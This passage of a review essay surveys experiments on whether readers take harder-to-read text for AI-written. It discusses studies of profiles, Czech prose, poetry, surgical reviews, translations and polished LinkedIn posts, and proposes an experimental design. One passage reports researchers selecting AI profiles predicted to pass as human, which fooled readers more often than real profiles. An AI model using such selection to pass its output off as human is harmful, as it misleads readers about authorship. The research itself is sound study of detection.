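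Readers were slightly more likely to suspect AI in profiles with more long words (odds ratio 1.034), but these profiles were less likely to be AI-written (0.783). Rare word pairs showed the same pattern (1.042 and 0.666). An odds ratio of 1.034 would raise the rate of suspicion from 46% to about 47%. Other cues influenced readers more. They were less suspicious of profiles that were longer (0.904), mentioned family (0.910) or used the first person (0.925), though none of these cues reliably distinguished AI profiles from human ones. Personal writing also tends to use short, common words, so some of the link between difficulty and suspicion may come from readers being less suspicious of personal content. The small odds ratio for long words fits this explanation.

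Readers did not seem to know that they were using difficulty. Halfway through the main experiments, participants explained one of their judgements, and two of the researchers sorted a sample of 800 explanations into types. None of the types was about a text being hard to read. About 3% of the explanations cited rare words as a sign of a human author, but participants were slightly more likely to suspect AI in profiles with more rare words. The skilled readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* were more explicit. Vocabulary featured in 53.1% of their explanations, and that category's description includes overly complex wording as a sign of AI.

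The profiles contained some evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote them. A separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to say who wrote them. A rule then classified a profile as AI-written if at least a third of the people who marked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged authorship directly.

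Jakesch and colleagues also tested whether they could use the cues readers rely on to make AI profiles seem more human. They had the same models write a large number of new profiles, used programs trained on readers' earlier judgements to predict which ones would seem human, and kept the top fifth. New participants took these selected profiles for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people and 51.6% for the models' ordinary profiles. On the freelancing site, the selected profiles passed as human 71% of the time.

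Because the models were the same, the cues must account for the difference. But the programs selected for every cue that readers responded to, and difficulty was only one. For example, an ordinary GPT-3 profile for the freelancing site lists degrees in electronics and computer science and experience with "large scale network infrastructure". A profile that the programs selected describes a mother of three who has lived in Iowa all her life and enjoys telling stories and making people laugh. The selected profile is easier to read, but also warmer and more personal, and the experiment cannot show which of these qualities readers responded to.

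### Czech texts with and without feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, asked readers directly how easy the texts felt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text in a Czech collection that includes fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then took a passage of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from the author's own. This produced 672 pairs in which both passages continued the same text, a closer match than in the other two studies.

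The readers were 254 native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, most of them with a university degree. Each saw 17 randomly chosen pairs of texts, plus three pairs as attention checks. For each pair, they first said which text was easier to read, then which one a human had written, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half learned after every pair whether they had been right and saw the two texts with the correct labels. The other half got their results only at the end.

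The preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) includes a sample pair of passages. In one, a mushroom expert declares his love for mushrooms, their smell, shape and colours, in a series of very short sentences. In the other, an unhappy conductor closes his eyes and imagines leading an orchestra in Osaka, while a woman he knows blows him a kiss from the violas. The mushroom passage is easier to read, and its repetition suggests that GPT-4o wrote it. The researchers ran GPT-4o at a "temperature" of 0, which means it always picked the most probable next word. This setting often leads to plain and repetitive prose, and may have done so here.

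Czech readers found the human text easier than the AI text in only about 30% of pairs. Similarly, in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited abstracts rated the AI-written ones as more readable than the human ones. Yet the Czech readers tended to say that a human had written whichever text they found easier.

Without feedback, readers were right 55.4% of the time (margin of error 52.0 to 58.7%). With feedback, they were right 65.1% of the time (62.4 to 67.8%). In a model that also included style, confidence and readers' backgrounds, the odds of a right answer without feedback were 7.87 times as high when readers found the human text easier as when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the odds were 3.39 times as high.

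These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how accurate readers were in each case. Let *a* be the accuracy when the human text felt easier, and *b* the accuracy when the AI text did. For the group without feedback,

0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.554

[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] = 7.87

The solution is about 0.85 for *a* and 0.43 for *b*. The same calculation for the feedback group gives 0.82 and 0.58.

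| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the human text felt easier (about 30% of pairs) | 85% | 82% |
| Accuracy when the AI text felt easier (about 70% of pairs) | 43% | 58% |
| Accuracy over all pairs | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| How often readers called the easier text human | 66% | 54% |

All the figures in this table except the overall accuracy are approximate reconstructions. The 30% is rounded for both groups. The odds ratios come from a model that holds other variables constant, so the real difference between the two accuracy rows was probably somewhat smaller.

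Readers without feedback made most of their mistakes by assuming that the text that felt harder was the AI one. They did very well on the minority of pairs in which the AI text did feel harder, and worse than chance on the rest. Feedback helped almost only on pairs in which the AI text felt easier.

A reader who always picked the harder text as the human one would have been right in about 70% of pairs, which is better than the average in either group. Difficulty was therefore a good cue in this experiment, but readers took it as a sign of AI.

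Readers also used the style of the texts. Milička and colleagues scored every text on eight dimensions of style that linguists had developed for Czech. One runs from static, noun-heavy writing to dynamic, verb-heavy writing. Another runs from prepared writing, such as scientific and administrative prose, to spontaneous writing, such as dialogue. Readers without feedback were more likely to be right when GPT-4o's continuation was more static, more prepared or more cohesive than the author's own, or covered more topics.

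This is probably because these readers expected AI to write in a formal, static way. They recognized GPT-4o's text when it was written that way, but when a human wrote that way, they mistook the human's text for AI. In the feedback group, none of these four differences in style had a reliable effect. The only difference that did was in how general or specific the texts were, with readers slightly better at spotting the AI text when it was more general than the human one.

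Formal style and difficulty overlap, because administrative prose is both formal and tiring to read. But the model controlled for the style scores, and perceived ease still had an odds ratio of 7.87, so how easy a text felt had an effect beyond how formal it was.

Readers without feedback were less accurate when they were more confident. Their odds of being right fell by about 13% with each extra point on the confidence scale, and when they chose 7, the maximum, they were right less than half the time. Confident readers in the feedback group were usually right. A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, and Milička and colleagues suspect that these readers had stuck to a faulty strategy.

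In the feedback group, each further pair raised the odds of a right answer by about 5%, which takes a reader from about 53% correct at the start of the session to about 75% at the end. The group without feedback showed no such trend. People who often used AI did no better than people who seldom did.

Differences between the studies may explain why feedback helped the Czech readers but not the readers of online profiles. The Czech readers saw two labelled texts side by side, which makes it easier to notice what distinguishes them, whereas the profile readers learned only whether they had judged a single text correctly. There may also have been little for the profile readers to learn, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had trained on the kind of profile they were imitating. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and its Czech prose was usually easier than the human text beside it, so readers who took the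 harder text for AI could be corrected many times in one session.

### Separating difficulty from the source

In all three studies, which covered two languages, several genres and three ways of asking about authorship, readers tended to take harder text for AI. But the AI text was easier on average in all of them, and none varied a text's difficulty while keeping its source the same. That would take four groups (easy and hard text from both AI and humans), and Markowitz's design had two of them. The table shows the average "human" ratings from his five-paper experiment.

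| | Easier summary | Harder summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.80 | Not tested |
| Scientists wrote it | Not tested | 4.29 |

If difficulty alone shaped readers' beliefs, a hard summary by GPT-4 would score about 4.29 and an easy one by scientists about 4.80. If readers were responding to something else in GPT-4's prose, its summaries would score about 4.80 regardless of difficulty.

The other two studies give some indirect evidence. In the data on online profiles, readers' suspicions were almost unrelated to who had actually written the profile. Controlling for the source therefore hardly changes the correlation between Flesch score and suspicion, which stays at about −0.12, so the link must exist among profiles with the same source. But hard and easy profiles also differ in topic and warmth, and nobody assigned these at random, so the correlation cannot show that readers responded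 to difficulty.

The direction of cause and effect in the Czech study is uncertain. A reader who has decided that a human wrote a text may like it better and then report that it was easier to read. Readers had to say which text was easier before they said who wrote it, which makes this less likely, but both texts were on the screen and they may already have decided. The feedback group provides better evidence. Its members came to recognise more of the human texts as human, so if belief shaped the feeling of ease, they should also have started to find more of the human texts easier. Instead, the share of human texts found easier stayed at about 30% in both groups. This suggests that the influence runs mainly from ease to belief. However, asking about ease just before authorship may have prompted people to use it as a cue, and in the preprint Milička and colleagues called the question of how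 readability affects authorship judgements exploratory.

The experiments closest to the missing design varied something other than difficulty. In *Distinguishing Human vs. AI-Generated Texts*, Melis, Kabanova and colleagues had 212 people judge who wrote short messages that varied in humour and emotional expression. Milička and colleagues describe two studies of essays by learners of English. In one, by Fleckenstein and colleagues, teachers judged essays of high and low quality, and experienced teachers identified the source somewhat more accurately when the essays were good. In the other, by De Wilde, the prompts told the AI to write at different levels of English. Both studies varied the AI's writing in ways that probably affect difficulty too, but a better essay can be either easier or harder to read. The results also measure how often teachers were right, which does not show whether they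 took the harder essays for AI.

Testing readers on texts where the AI writing is harder than the human writing would also help, because there the rule that harder text is AI gives the right answer. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, ten human texts averaged about 80 on the Flesch scale, easy enough for an 11-year-old, while ten AI texts averaged 39, which is college level. Readers who take difficulty as a sign of AI should do well on these texts. Readers who call GPT-4's summaries human because of some other quality in AI prose should still mistake the AI texts for human ones.

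## Why difficulty might suggest a machine

Three studies found that readers took harder text for AI, but none was designed to find out why. Perhaps readers enjoy easy text and assume that what they enjoy is human. Perhaps they mistake difficult text for the nonsense that older language models wrote. They may also imagine machine prose as stiff and formal, in which case difficulty matters only because stiff prose is usually hard to read. One could also reasonably argue that readers should do the opposite and take hard text for human work, since it seems to need effort or intelligence. Writing out each argument step by step helps show which steps have evidence behind them.

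### Enjoyment as evidence of a human author

1. Readers like a text more when it is easy to understand.
2. Readers expect to like human writing more than AI writing.
3. When readers do not know who wrote a text, they go by how much they like it.
4. Therefore, readers tend to think that a human wrote the easier text.

This argument comes from a study of poetry, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They collected five short poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary writer Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5, the early model also used in Chein's study, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five. In their first experiment, 1,634 Americans each read the five real poems and five imitations for one poet and said whether a human or an AI had written each one.

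Readers were right 46.6% of the time, which over 16,340 judgements is reliably worse than guessing. The odds that a reader called a poem human were about a quarter lower if a poet had written it than if ChatGPT had. Most participants knew little about poetry (about 90% read it a few times a year or less), but the more experienced ones did no better unless they had already seen the poems. Readers also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.005, so any shared rule explains only a small part of their answers.

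In the second experiment, 696 new participants rated ten of the poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and meaning. Porter and Machery told one group that a poet had written every poem and another that an AI had. They told the third group nothing, and asked its members to judge, after rating each poem, whether a human or an AI had written it.

Across the three groups, readers rated the overall quality of ChatGPT's poems about one point higher than that of the poets' poems on a seven-point scale. But the group that believed an AI had written all the poems gave ratings 0.81 points lower than the group that believed poets had written them.

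Readers who were told nothing about the author again called ChatGPT's poems human more often than the poets'. That difference disappeared when Porter and Machery took the quality ratings into account. "Human" answers were most closely related to ratings of how well a poem conveyed an image, a theme or a mood. Porter and Machery conclude that readers found the imitations easier to interpret, liked them for it, and mistook that preference for a sign of human authorship.

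The evidence that the poets' poems were harder is indirect, because Porter and Machery did not ask readers about difficulty. They cite the explanations that participants in the first experiment could add to their answers, in which some version of "doesn't make sense" appears 144 times about the poets' poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. They also compare the poems' subject matter. T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" satirises a defunct newspaper, likens its readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist, while ChatGPT's imitation of Sylvia Plath is about sadness.

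The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but objects to the word "indistinguishable". *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives a crude rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet or a single couplet, or if it has four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time for both ChatGPT's poems and the poets'. It works because ChatGPT wrote nearly everything in the same few forms, in regular metre and in easier words than the poets used.

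Davis devised the rule after seeing which poems were written by AI and which by humans. He also tried it on a 1987 anthology of 702 poems, all by humans, and it was right 85% of the time. That test measures how often the rule misclassifies human poems as AI, but not how well it would work on poems from another model or prompt.

Even so, Davis is right that the poems differed in ways that readers could have used. The two findings are compatible, because readers seem to have taken the best clue, full rhyme, as a sign of the wrong author. Every line rhymed in 89% of ChatGPT's poems and 40% of the poets', but participants were, if anything, more likely to call a fully rhymed poem human. That tendency fell short of the strict threshold that Porter and Machery had set in advance. The Czech readers made a similar mistake with difficulty, which was also a good clue.

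Davis's complaint about the choice of poets is more relevant to the link with difficulty. Few of the ten wrote for a mass audience, and he suspects that readers would have liked Longfellow, Kipling or Frost better. If so, the experiment compared easy machine verse with hard human verse, and difficulty changed along with source, as it did in Markowitz's summaries. The argument could be tested by using human poems that are as easy as the imitations. If it is right, readers should no longer prefer the imitations or take them for human more often than the real poems.

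A taste for accessible verse is older than language models. Davis describes an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students commented on poems without knowing who wrote them. They liked a sentimental ballad but disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

### Does liking come first?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 230 readers whom Porter and Machery had told nothing about who wrote the poems. Their method allows for some readers saying "human" more often than others, and for some poems looking more human to everyone. For each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that the reader called it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. The figure was almost the same for ChatGPT's poems (11.7) and the poets' (11.4).

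This is more than enough to account for the readers' mistake. They rated ChatGPT's poems 1.12 points higher than the poets', which at 11.5 percentage points per rating point implies a gap of about 13 points in "human" answers. The actual gap was 6 points, with readers calling 61% of ChatGPT's poems human and 55% of the poets'. Something else about the poets' work must therefore have pushed readers about 7 points towards the right answer, though their preference for ChatGPT's poems outweighed it. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten poems and assumes that the relationship found within one reader's ratings also holds between the two sets of poems.

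Chen and colleagues also analysed a much larger collection of judgements about pictures. A blogger had posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones humans had made and which was their favourite. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged its source, 76.6% called it human, while other people called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. All 50 pictures were called human more often by people who had chosen them as favourites, and the difference was about as large for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones. Pictures have no reading difficulty, so this result concerns only the step from liking a work to believing that a human made it.

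Neither set of data shows that liking comes first. Chen and colleagues describe four processes that could produce the link, and conclude that their data cannot separate them:

- People may enjoy a work more because they already suspect that a human made it.
- People may suspect a human because they enjoy the work, as Porter and Machery believe.
- Something else in a person's response, such as a sense that the maker meant something by the work, may raise both.
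- People may simply want their answers to agree with each other.

A reader's belief about who wrote a poem could well come first and influence how much they like it. Readers rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written. Telling readers that a poet, rather than an AI, wrote the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. Belief about the author could therefore produce almost all of the difference in liking. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of believing the author was human, though, because Porter and Machery's label named a famous poet, and a name like Shakespeare's suggests more than that.

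Readers rated each poem before answering the question about its author. But the consent page had told them the study was about perceptions of authorship, so they may have started guessing who wrote each poem as soon as they began reading it.

The picture data also contain evidence for both directions. The link was strongest, at 24.8 percentage points, among people who thought worst of AI art, as one would expect if suspecting a machine makes people enjoy a picture less. It was still 16.6 points among those who thought best of AI art. They should have less reason to mind, though they may value human authorship too.

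If readers form a belief about who wrote a text before they decide whether they like it, liking can't explain why difficult text suggests a machine. Something else about easy text would have to make readers think a human wrote it, and they would then enjoy it because of that belief.

### Difficulty mistaken for nonsense

1. Older language models often wrote text that did not make sense.
2. Readers therefore treat text that does not make sense as a sign of AI.
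3. Readers cannot easily tell text that makes no sense from text that they fail to understand.
4. Therefore, readers tend to think that AI wrote the harder text.

On this account, readers are applying a rule that once worked. In the early studies that Chein and colleagues review, people could detect text from less advanced models, but with newer models they often do no better than chance. The same happened with poetry. In an experiment that Porter and Machery cite, people could tell GPT-2's poems from human ones, as long as nobody had selected the model's best poems. Nonsense was also still a somewhat reliable sign of AI authorship in the profiles Jakesch studied, which were written by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

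Meaningless lines were already becoming a less useful sign of AI writing by the time of ChatGPT 3.5. Davis found only a few in its poems, such as "I felt the world amass". Today's models are far more capable, so this sign has probably lost most of its remaining value.

Some readers do seem to treat text that doesn't make sense as a sign of AI. Chen and colleagues sorted readers' explanations from Porter and Machery's first experiment by keyword. When an explanation mentioned errors, inconsistencies or things that make no sense, the reader had judged the text human only 26% of the time, compared with 53% across all explanations.

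It is less clear how often readers confuse difficulty with nonsense. The 144 and 29 complaints that a poem made no sense make up only about 3% of the 5,238 explanations participants wrote. The complaints are also counted by who actually wrote the poem, so they include those from readers who still thought a human had written it.

Porter and Machery's best evidence for the liking argument fits this one equally well. The quality most closely related to "human" answers was how well a poem conveyed an image, theme or mood. A reader who sees what a poem is about has no reason to think it nonsense, even without enjoying it.

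The argument is more convincing for Eliot than for freelancers. Jakesch's profiles were easy to follow even when they used long words, for example when an accountant "possesses extensive professional experience." In Markowitz's experiments, a scientist-written summary full of unexplained abbreviations could more plausibly have seemed like gibberish to a lay reader.

If the rule is left over from older models, it should also fade as people get used to fluent chatbots. The Czech study provides little evidence of this, since readers who often used AI were no more accurate than others. However, accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether someone has given up a particular rule.

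### A picture of machine prose

1. Readers think of AI prose as formal and impersonal.
2. Formal and impersonal prose is usually harder to read.
3. Readers attribute a text to AI when it resembles their idea of AI prose.
4. Therefore, readers attribute harder text to AI more often, even if its difficulty has no influence on them.

The Czech readers and Jakesch's readers behaved as if they had such a picture. Melis and colleagues also found that humour and emotion in short messages influenced whether readers thought a human had written them.

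Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked readers to describe how they picture AI writing. All 76 participants worked or studied in higher education, and many taught writing. Fifteen met in small groups and sorted three research abstracts: one by an undergraduate, one by ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and one by a human and an AI together. The other 61 worked online, comparing a student's abstract with a ChatGPT version and marking the passages that influenced their judgment.

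Participants connected personality almost exclusively with humans. None described AI writing as natural or as having a human voice, and one thought a supposed AI text sounded "soulless". Five of the six groups noticed that one abstract opened with a rhetorical question, which participants consistently took as a sign of a human writer. They also tended to attribute grammatical mistakes to students and correct grammar to machines.

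However, readers may also suspect AI when a text is easy to read. One of Velasquez and Teston's participants found a text "too slick" to be human. In the explanations that Chen and colleagues sorted, people who called a poem too perfect, too clean or too smooth judged it human only 19% of the time. That figure rests on fewer than 40 explanations, but the same complaint was more common about pictures, and there the figure was 28%. Smooth prose is usually easy to read, so a reader who imagines AI writing as both formal and slick has reasons to suspect both hard and easy text.

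The stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal also fails to explain how readers judged the poems. ChatGPT wrote the regular, rhyming ones, while the difficult ones included work by Allen Ginsberg and Plath, which is neither formal nor impersonal. A poem's use of the first person did not reliably affect readers' verdicts. Among the Czech readers, how easy a text felt still mattered after Milička and colleagues controlled for its style. The stereotype best explains judgments of the online profiles, where personal detail was one of the cues readers used most.

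Readers' judgments also depend on what they expect of the person who might have written the text. Velasquez and Teston's participants knew that any human author would be an undergraduate, and one of them took colons, dashes and semicolons as evidence of AI because "students don't know how to do that." Sophisticated writing suggested a machine to this reader because they expected little of the human. The same punctuation in an essay by a famous novelist would hardly have raised suspicion.

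### Why hard text might look human

1. Hard text seems to have taken more effort or intelligence to write.
2. Readers credit humans with more effort or intelligence than machines.
3. Therefore, readers should tend to think that a human wrote the harder text.

Many writers act as if the first of these claims were true. When the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The strategy makes some sense. People with larger vocabularies tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and a reader who assumes that an author is writing as simply as possible may conclude from complicated prose that the ideas are difficult.

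Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether complex writing makes a writer seem more intelligent. The table gives the average ratings from his five experiments. Readers rated the writer's intelligence from 1 to 7, except in the first row, where they decided whether to admit an applicant, on a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission).

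| What made the text harder | Readers | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in a thesaurus, in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes, author named | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translation, author not named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Original long words in a sociology abstract, compared with shorter ones | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
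| A font that is hard to read | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Readers thought less of the author when long words, a complex translation or an awkward font made the text harder to read. Oppenheimer's explanation is that low processing fluency made a poor impression, which readers blamed on the author. When the print was faint, readers could see that the printer was at fault. They corrected for the difficulty, apparently too much, because they rated the author a point higher than readers of the clear copy did.

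The statistical evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern of results suggests. Oppenheimer reports a significant result for the application essays, but his test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Descartes and font results pass that threshold only on a one-sided test. The main support for his conclusion is that the effects were in the same direction in all four experiments, which used different materials.

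Markowitz found the reverse, that readers judged the writers of complex summaries to be slightly more intelligent. Oppenheimer studied needless complexity and expected readers to allow for how complex a given kind of text should be. The two results may therefore be compatible, since people expect science to be hard.

Markowitz's readers were also more inclined to suspect AI behind those same summaries, which is a bigger problem for the claim that intelligence points to a human. People also disagree about what impressive work implies about its maker. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, 477 people said their main strategy was to treat technically impressive art as AI-made, while 182 said they treated it as human.

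Effort may be a better explanation than intelligence. Psychologists call the tendency to judge a work by the labour behind it the *effort heuristic*. In experiments Justin Kruger and three colleagues published in 2004, people rated the same poem, painting or suit of armour more highly when told it had taken longer to make.

The heuristic has had a mixed record since. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *“The Effort Heuristic” Revisited*, repeated two of the experiments. The one with paintings replicated, but the one with a poem failed at the first attempt and gave mixed results at the second. The effect also seems to depend on beliefs about art. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people inferred quality from effort when they were thinking of good art as the result of effort, but not when they were thinking of it as the result of talent. The effect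 may reverse for amateur work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect" in undergraduates' ratings of everyday drawings.

The argument also needs a step that none of these experiments tested. The experimenters told participants how much effort a work had taken, then asked them to judge its quality. A reader of an unsigned text would have to infer effort from difficulty, and then a human author from effort. Anyone who has used a chatbot knows that it can fill a page with long words in seconds.

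### Reasons that readers give

Much of the support for the arguments about nonsense and formal prose comes from readers' accounts of their own judgements, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Velasquez and Teston use the term "felt sense" for a hunch about a text that readers have before they can put it into words. Their participants often had such a hunch but struggled to justify it. One could only point to "something about the language pattern."

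The reasons participants gave often conflicted. Some thought an abstract that followed genre conventions must be a student's, while others thought it must be AI's. One participant hoped a human had written an abstract because it was engaging and well argued, but feared for the same reasons that AI had. Another began to explain a verdict, then said "the more I think the reverse might be true." Velasquez and Teston wonder whether some participants started with a feeling and looked for a reason to fit it.

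That study was small and exploratory, and its two researchers sorted the comments without formally measuring how far they agreed. But the picture test supports the same suspicion on a much larger scale. Of the people who named a favourite, 3,703 said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands, and 1,209 said they had judged good or creative art to be human. Favourites were 23.4 percentage points more likely to get the answer "human" in the first group and 23.8 points more likely in the second, although liking should have influenced the second group far more if these descriptions were accurate. Only 1.7% of the explanations people wrote about the pictures mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning.

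Readers' silence about a cue, like that of Jakesch's participants about difficulty, is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect on them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that varies the text and records readers' judgments does not rely on readers to explain their reasons. It would start with matched human and AI texts and change one feature at a time, so that difficulty is no longer tied to either source. The table shows how readers' beliefs should change under each explanation.

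| Change to the text | Enjoyment as evidence | Mistaken for nonsense | Formal stereotype | Effort or intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-read type, no reason given | Towards AI | Little change | No change | No change |
| The same type, with a note blaming the display | No change, or towards human | Little change | No change | No change |
| Plain words, but sentences that do not follow from each other | Towards AI | Towards AI | Little change | Unclear |
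| Formal wording that readers find just as easy | No change | No change | Towards AI | Little change |
| Learned allusions and rare words, well used | Towards AI | Towards AI | Little change | Towards human |

The most informative comparison is between hard-to-read type with and without the note blaming the display. It adapts Oppenheimer's awkward font and faint print, and leaves the wording unchanged. The note should make a difference only if readers treat their own ease or enjoyment as information about the author. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test, in which researchers would draw people's attention to an irrelevant cause of their enjoyment. If belief about the author comes first and enjoyment follows, that reminder should change little.

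The note could have side effects, such as making people read more carefully, so another group should see an equally long note about something irrelevant. The instructions should also appear in the awkward type, as they did in Oppenheimer's experiment, because readers might otherwise think the author chose it. Finally, separate groups should rate enjoyment and authorship, because readers who rate both may make one answer fit the other.

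Porter and Machery's public data would allow a quick first check of whether readers make allowances for difficulty when they can see its cause. Four of the five real Chaucer poems appeared in Middle English, and the old spelling is an obvious reason why they are hard. Eliot's poems have no equally obvious reason for their difficulty. If readers make such allowances, they should have called Chaucer's poems human more often than Eliot's. The comparison can only be suggestive, because Middle English is itself a hint that the author was medieval.

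The full experiment would need far more people than Oppenheimer's 27. Suppose awkward type shifted "human" ratings by about half a point (with a standard deviation of 1.4), as much as the difference between simple and complex summaries in Markowitz's five-paper experiment, and the note removed that shift completely. If each reader judged one text, the experiment would need about 240 readers in each of four groups (normal or awkward type, with or without the note) to have an 80% chance of detecting the note's effect. It would need more if the note removed only part of the shift.

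## Where the link weakens or reverses

The experiments that linked difficulty with suspicion of AI mostly tested ordinary readers on short texts, and the models that wrote those texts are now old. Other genres, newer models and more experienced readers are harder tests of the claim. Readers in these cases might no longer treat difficulty as a sign of AI, which would weaken the link. Or they might still do so while AI text changes, in which case the same habit would make them right in one study and wrong in the next, but the link would not have weakened.

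### Surgeons judging surgical reviews

In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI writing tools and four surgeons in training to each write a short review comparing keyhole and robotic liver surgery. Three experienced liver surgeons marked the 14 anonymous texts and said whether a human or an AI had written each one.

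Here the AI text was harder to read than the human text, unlike in Markowitz's experiments. The human reviews averaged 26.2 on the Flesch scale and the AI reviews 17.7, where lower scores mean harder text. Judges who assume hard text is AI-written should do well on such material, and these judges did. The three judges were right in 11 of 12 judgments of human texts and 22 of 30 judgments of AI texts, which gives a d′ of about 2.

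However, difficulty does not seem to have guided the judges. DeTemple and colleagues found an average Flesch score of 20.5 for the ten texts that at least one judge took for human and 19.3 for the four that none did. Those ten include all four human reviews, which were easier to read. The other six, all AI reviews, average about 16.7, which makes them slightly harder than the four AI reviews that fooled nobody. A 2.6-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the link.

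The judges' verdicts followed their opinion of the texts more closely. On the German school scale, where 1 is the best mark, reviews they took for human averaged 1.96 and those they recognised as AI averaged 2.80. The average for AI reviews they mistook for human ones works out at about 2.2, so the human reviews' better quality does not fully explain the gap.

The study is small, and the tools date from before the release of Google's Bard in 2023. Its texts also varied little in difficulty, and nearly all would count as graduate-level reading. Measured complexity may also matter less to specialists, since a word like "laparoscopic" lowers a text's Flesch score but is easy for a liver surgeon to read.

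### Translated novels

Readers can find fiction hard to read even when it has no long words. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare two English translations of the opening of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel. One was the published translation by a professional. The other came from an automated process in which GPT-5.4 translated the text in pieces and Claude Opus 4.6 helped review and revise them. Each excerpt was about 8,000 words long, and each reader compared translations of two books, for 30 comparisons in total.

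The machine translation was usually less smooth to read. Readers complained about its sentence structure after 15 of 30 readings, and about its smoothness and ease of following after 11 each, while no complaint about the human versions came up more than five times. In one novel, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience" where the human translator wrote that they "won't do what they're told to". Both phrases use ordinary words, so a readability formula would miss most of what bothered the reader.

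These readers identified the machine's version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, no better than chance, though they should have found it fairly easily if clumsy prose reads as AI. Yet in 28 of the 30, they believed a human had written the version they preferred. That includes all 11 readers who preferred the machine's version and 17 of the 19 who preferred the professional's. Those 17 were the only readers who guessed correctly.

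So these readers seemed to assume that the version that reads better is human. The rule failed because they disagreed about which version that was. Two people read each book, and they preferred the same version for only six of the 15 books. Smoothness was the most common reason for preferring the human translation, given by 15 of 19 readers, but five of the 11 who preferred the machine translation gave the same reason. Perceived difficulty could therefore be strongly linked to each reader's beliefs about authorship while the measured difficulty of the text predicted very little. It is also unclear here whether readers' preferences shaped their guesses or the reverse, because they had guessed the source of each version separately before they compared the two.

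Ten of the readers' 30 explanations relied on what Ferstler and colleagues call folk theories, general beliefs about AI such as that dashes are a classic sign of it or that it avoids swearing. Five of those guesses were right and five were wrong. Guesses that pointed to awkward sentences or bad grammar did somewhat better, with seven right and four wrong. Guesses that cited voice or emotional tone did worst, with two right and five wrong, mostly because readers found the human translation "flat" or "mechanical". These counts are too small to rank the cues with any certainty.

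Translation can also make human prose sound odd. One reader preferred the human translation of a French novel but noticed French sentence patterns in it and concluded that a machine had translated it.

### Posts that AI has polished

Much of the writing people read online started as a human draft that a chatbot then improved. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3, rework six real posts from before 2020. They used four prompts, ranging from "Refine this post" to one that also asked for an additional idea. Each of 214 LinkedIn users read one original and three reworked posts, without labels and never two versions of the same post, and afterwards judged whether a human had written each one without AI.

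Joos and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding, from readers' 49.1% accuracy, that they could not detect the alteration. Three quarters of the posts were AI-altered and readers leaned towards "human", which lowers accuracy whatever their skill. Excluding "don't know" answers, readers called 25% of the original posts AI and 50% of the altered ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.68, higher than the 0.40 in Chein's study of short news and science items. The lean towards "human" is also clear, with c at about −0.34.

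Readers may have been noticing length and formatting. The altered posts were on average 42% longer, with 92% more paragraphs and 97% more special characters, but their vocabulary was about as varied. Claude altered the posts more than Gemma did, and readers flagged Claude's versions more often (48.9% against 37.2%). How much a post's meaning had changed made no difference.

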